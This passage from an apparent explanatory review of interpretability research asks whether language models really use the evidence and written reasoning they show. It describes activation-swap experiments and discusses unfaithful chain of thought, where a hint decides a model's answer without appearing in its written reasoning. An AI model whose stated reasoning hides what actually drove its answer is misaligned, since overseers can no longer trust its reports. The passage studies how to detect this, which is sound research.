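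Behaviour can therefore count strongly against a claim that a model based its answer on particular support. If the answer stays the same when that support is corrupted, and no other evidence could have sustained it, the model probably wasn't relying on that support. Behaviour is much less useful for confirming such a claim, because when the working is correct, GPT-4o would give the same answer whether it followed the working, copied its last line, or did both.

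The results for confidence are ambiguous for a similar reason. On science questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's average reported confidence was 0.943 when it had good evidence. Adding sentences that contradicted half of that evidence left its confidence at 0.945 and its accuracy unchanged. The model might have detected that the new sentences were false and discounted them, which would be a sign of good reasoning, or barely responded to them, which would be a sign of bad reasoning. Only an intervention on what the model computed from those sentences could distinguish these explanations.

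### Larger models, harder questions and longer reasoning

Researchers have been able to run these tests on large models. Prakash and colleagues also examined Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which has nearly six times as many weights as their main model, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of methods in models of very different sizes. But the newest model in the four intervention studies is Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, and results for one model may not carry over to another. Feucht and colleagues say they can't assume their findings hold beyond Llama-3.1-8B.

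The narrow tasks are a bigger limitation. Most prompts follow a template, and the interventions measure a short answer that the model produces immediately. The answers follow with certainty from the prompt or from well-known facts, whereas a badge record in a case file supports the conclusion that the suspect was there without guaranteeing it. None of the four studies tests whether a model weighs uncertain evidence properly, or what it does when either of two independent pieces of evidence would be enough.

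Models that reason in writing before they answer raise a further problem, because much of the causal path from question to answer runs through the text. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of converting the hexadecimal number 66666 into decimal. A model may be unable to do this in one step, but it can write out the conversion, arrive at 419,430, and refer back to that number later. The written step is then part of the reasoning, and a researcher can test it by editing the text, without finding the right activations.

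Unlike an intermediate result of this kind, a hint can influence a model at many points without the model ever writing it down. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes could easily identify the hinted option at the start of the written reasoning and near the end, but hardly at all in the middle. A swap in the middle might therefore detect no influence from the hint, even if the hint decided the answer.

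For the case-file model, a researcher could run the same file twice, once with a note that the lead detective thinks the suspect was inside and once with a note that he thinks the suspect was elsewhere. She would keep the written reasoning from the first run fixed and, when the model gives its answer, replace only the activations that carry the note with those from the second run. If the answer changes, the note affected it directly, whatever reasoning the model wrote. If it doesn't, the note may still have affected the answer by changing the reasoning. She can check by giving the model the note from the first run with the reasoning it wrote in the second.
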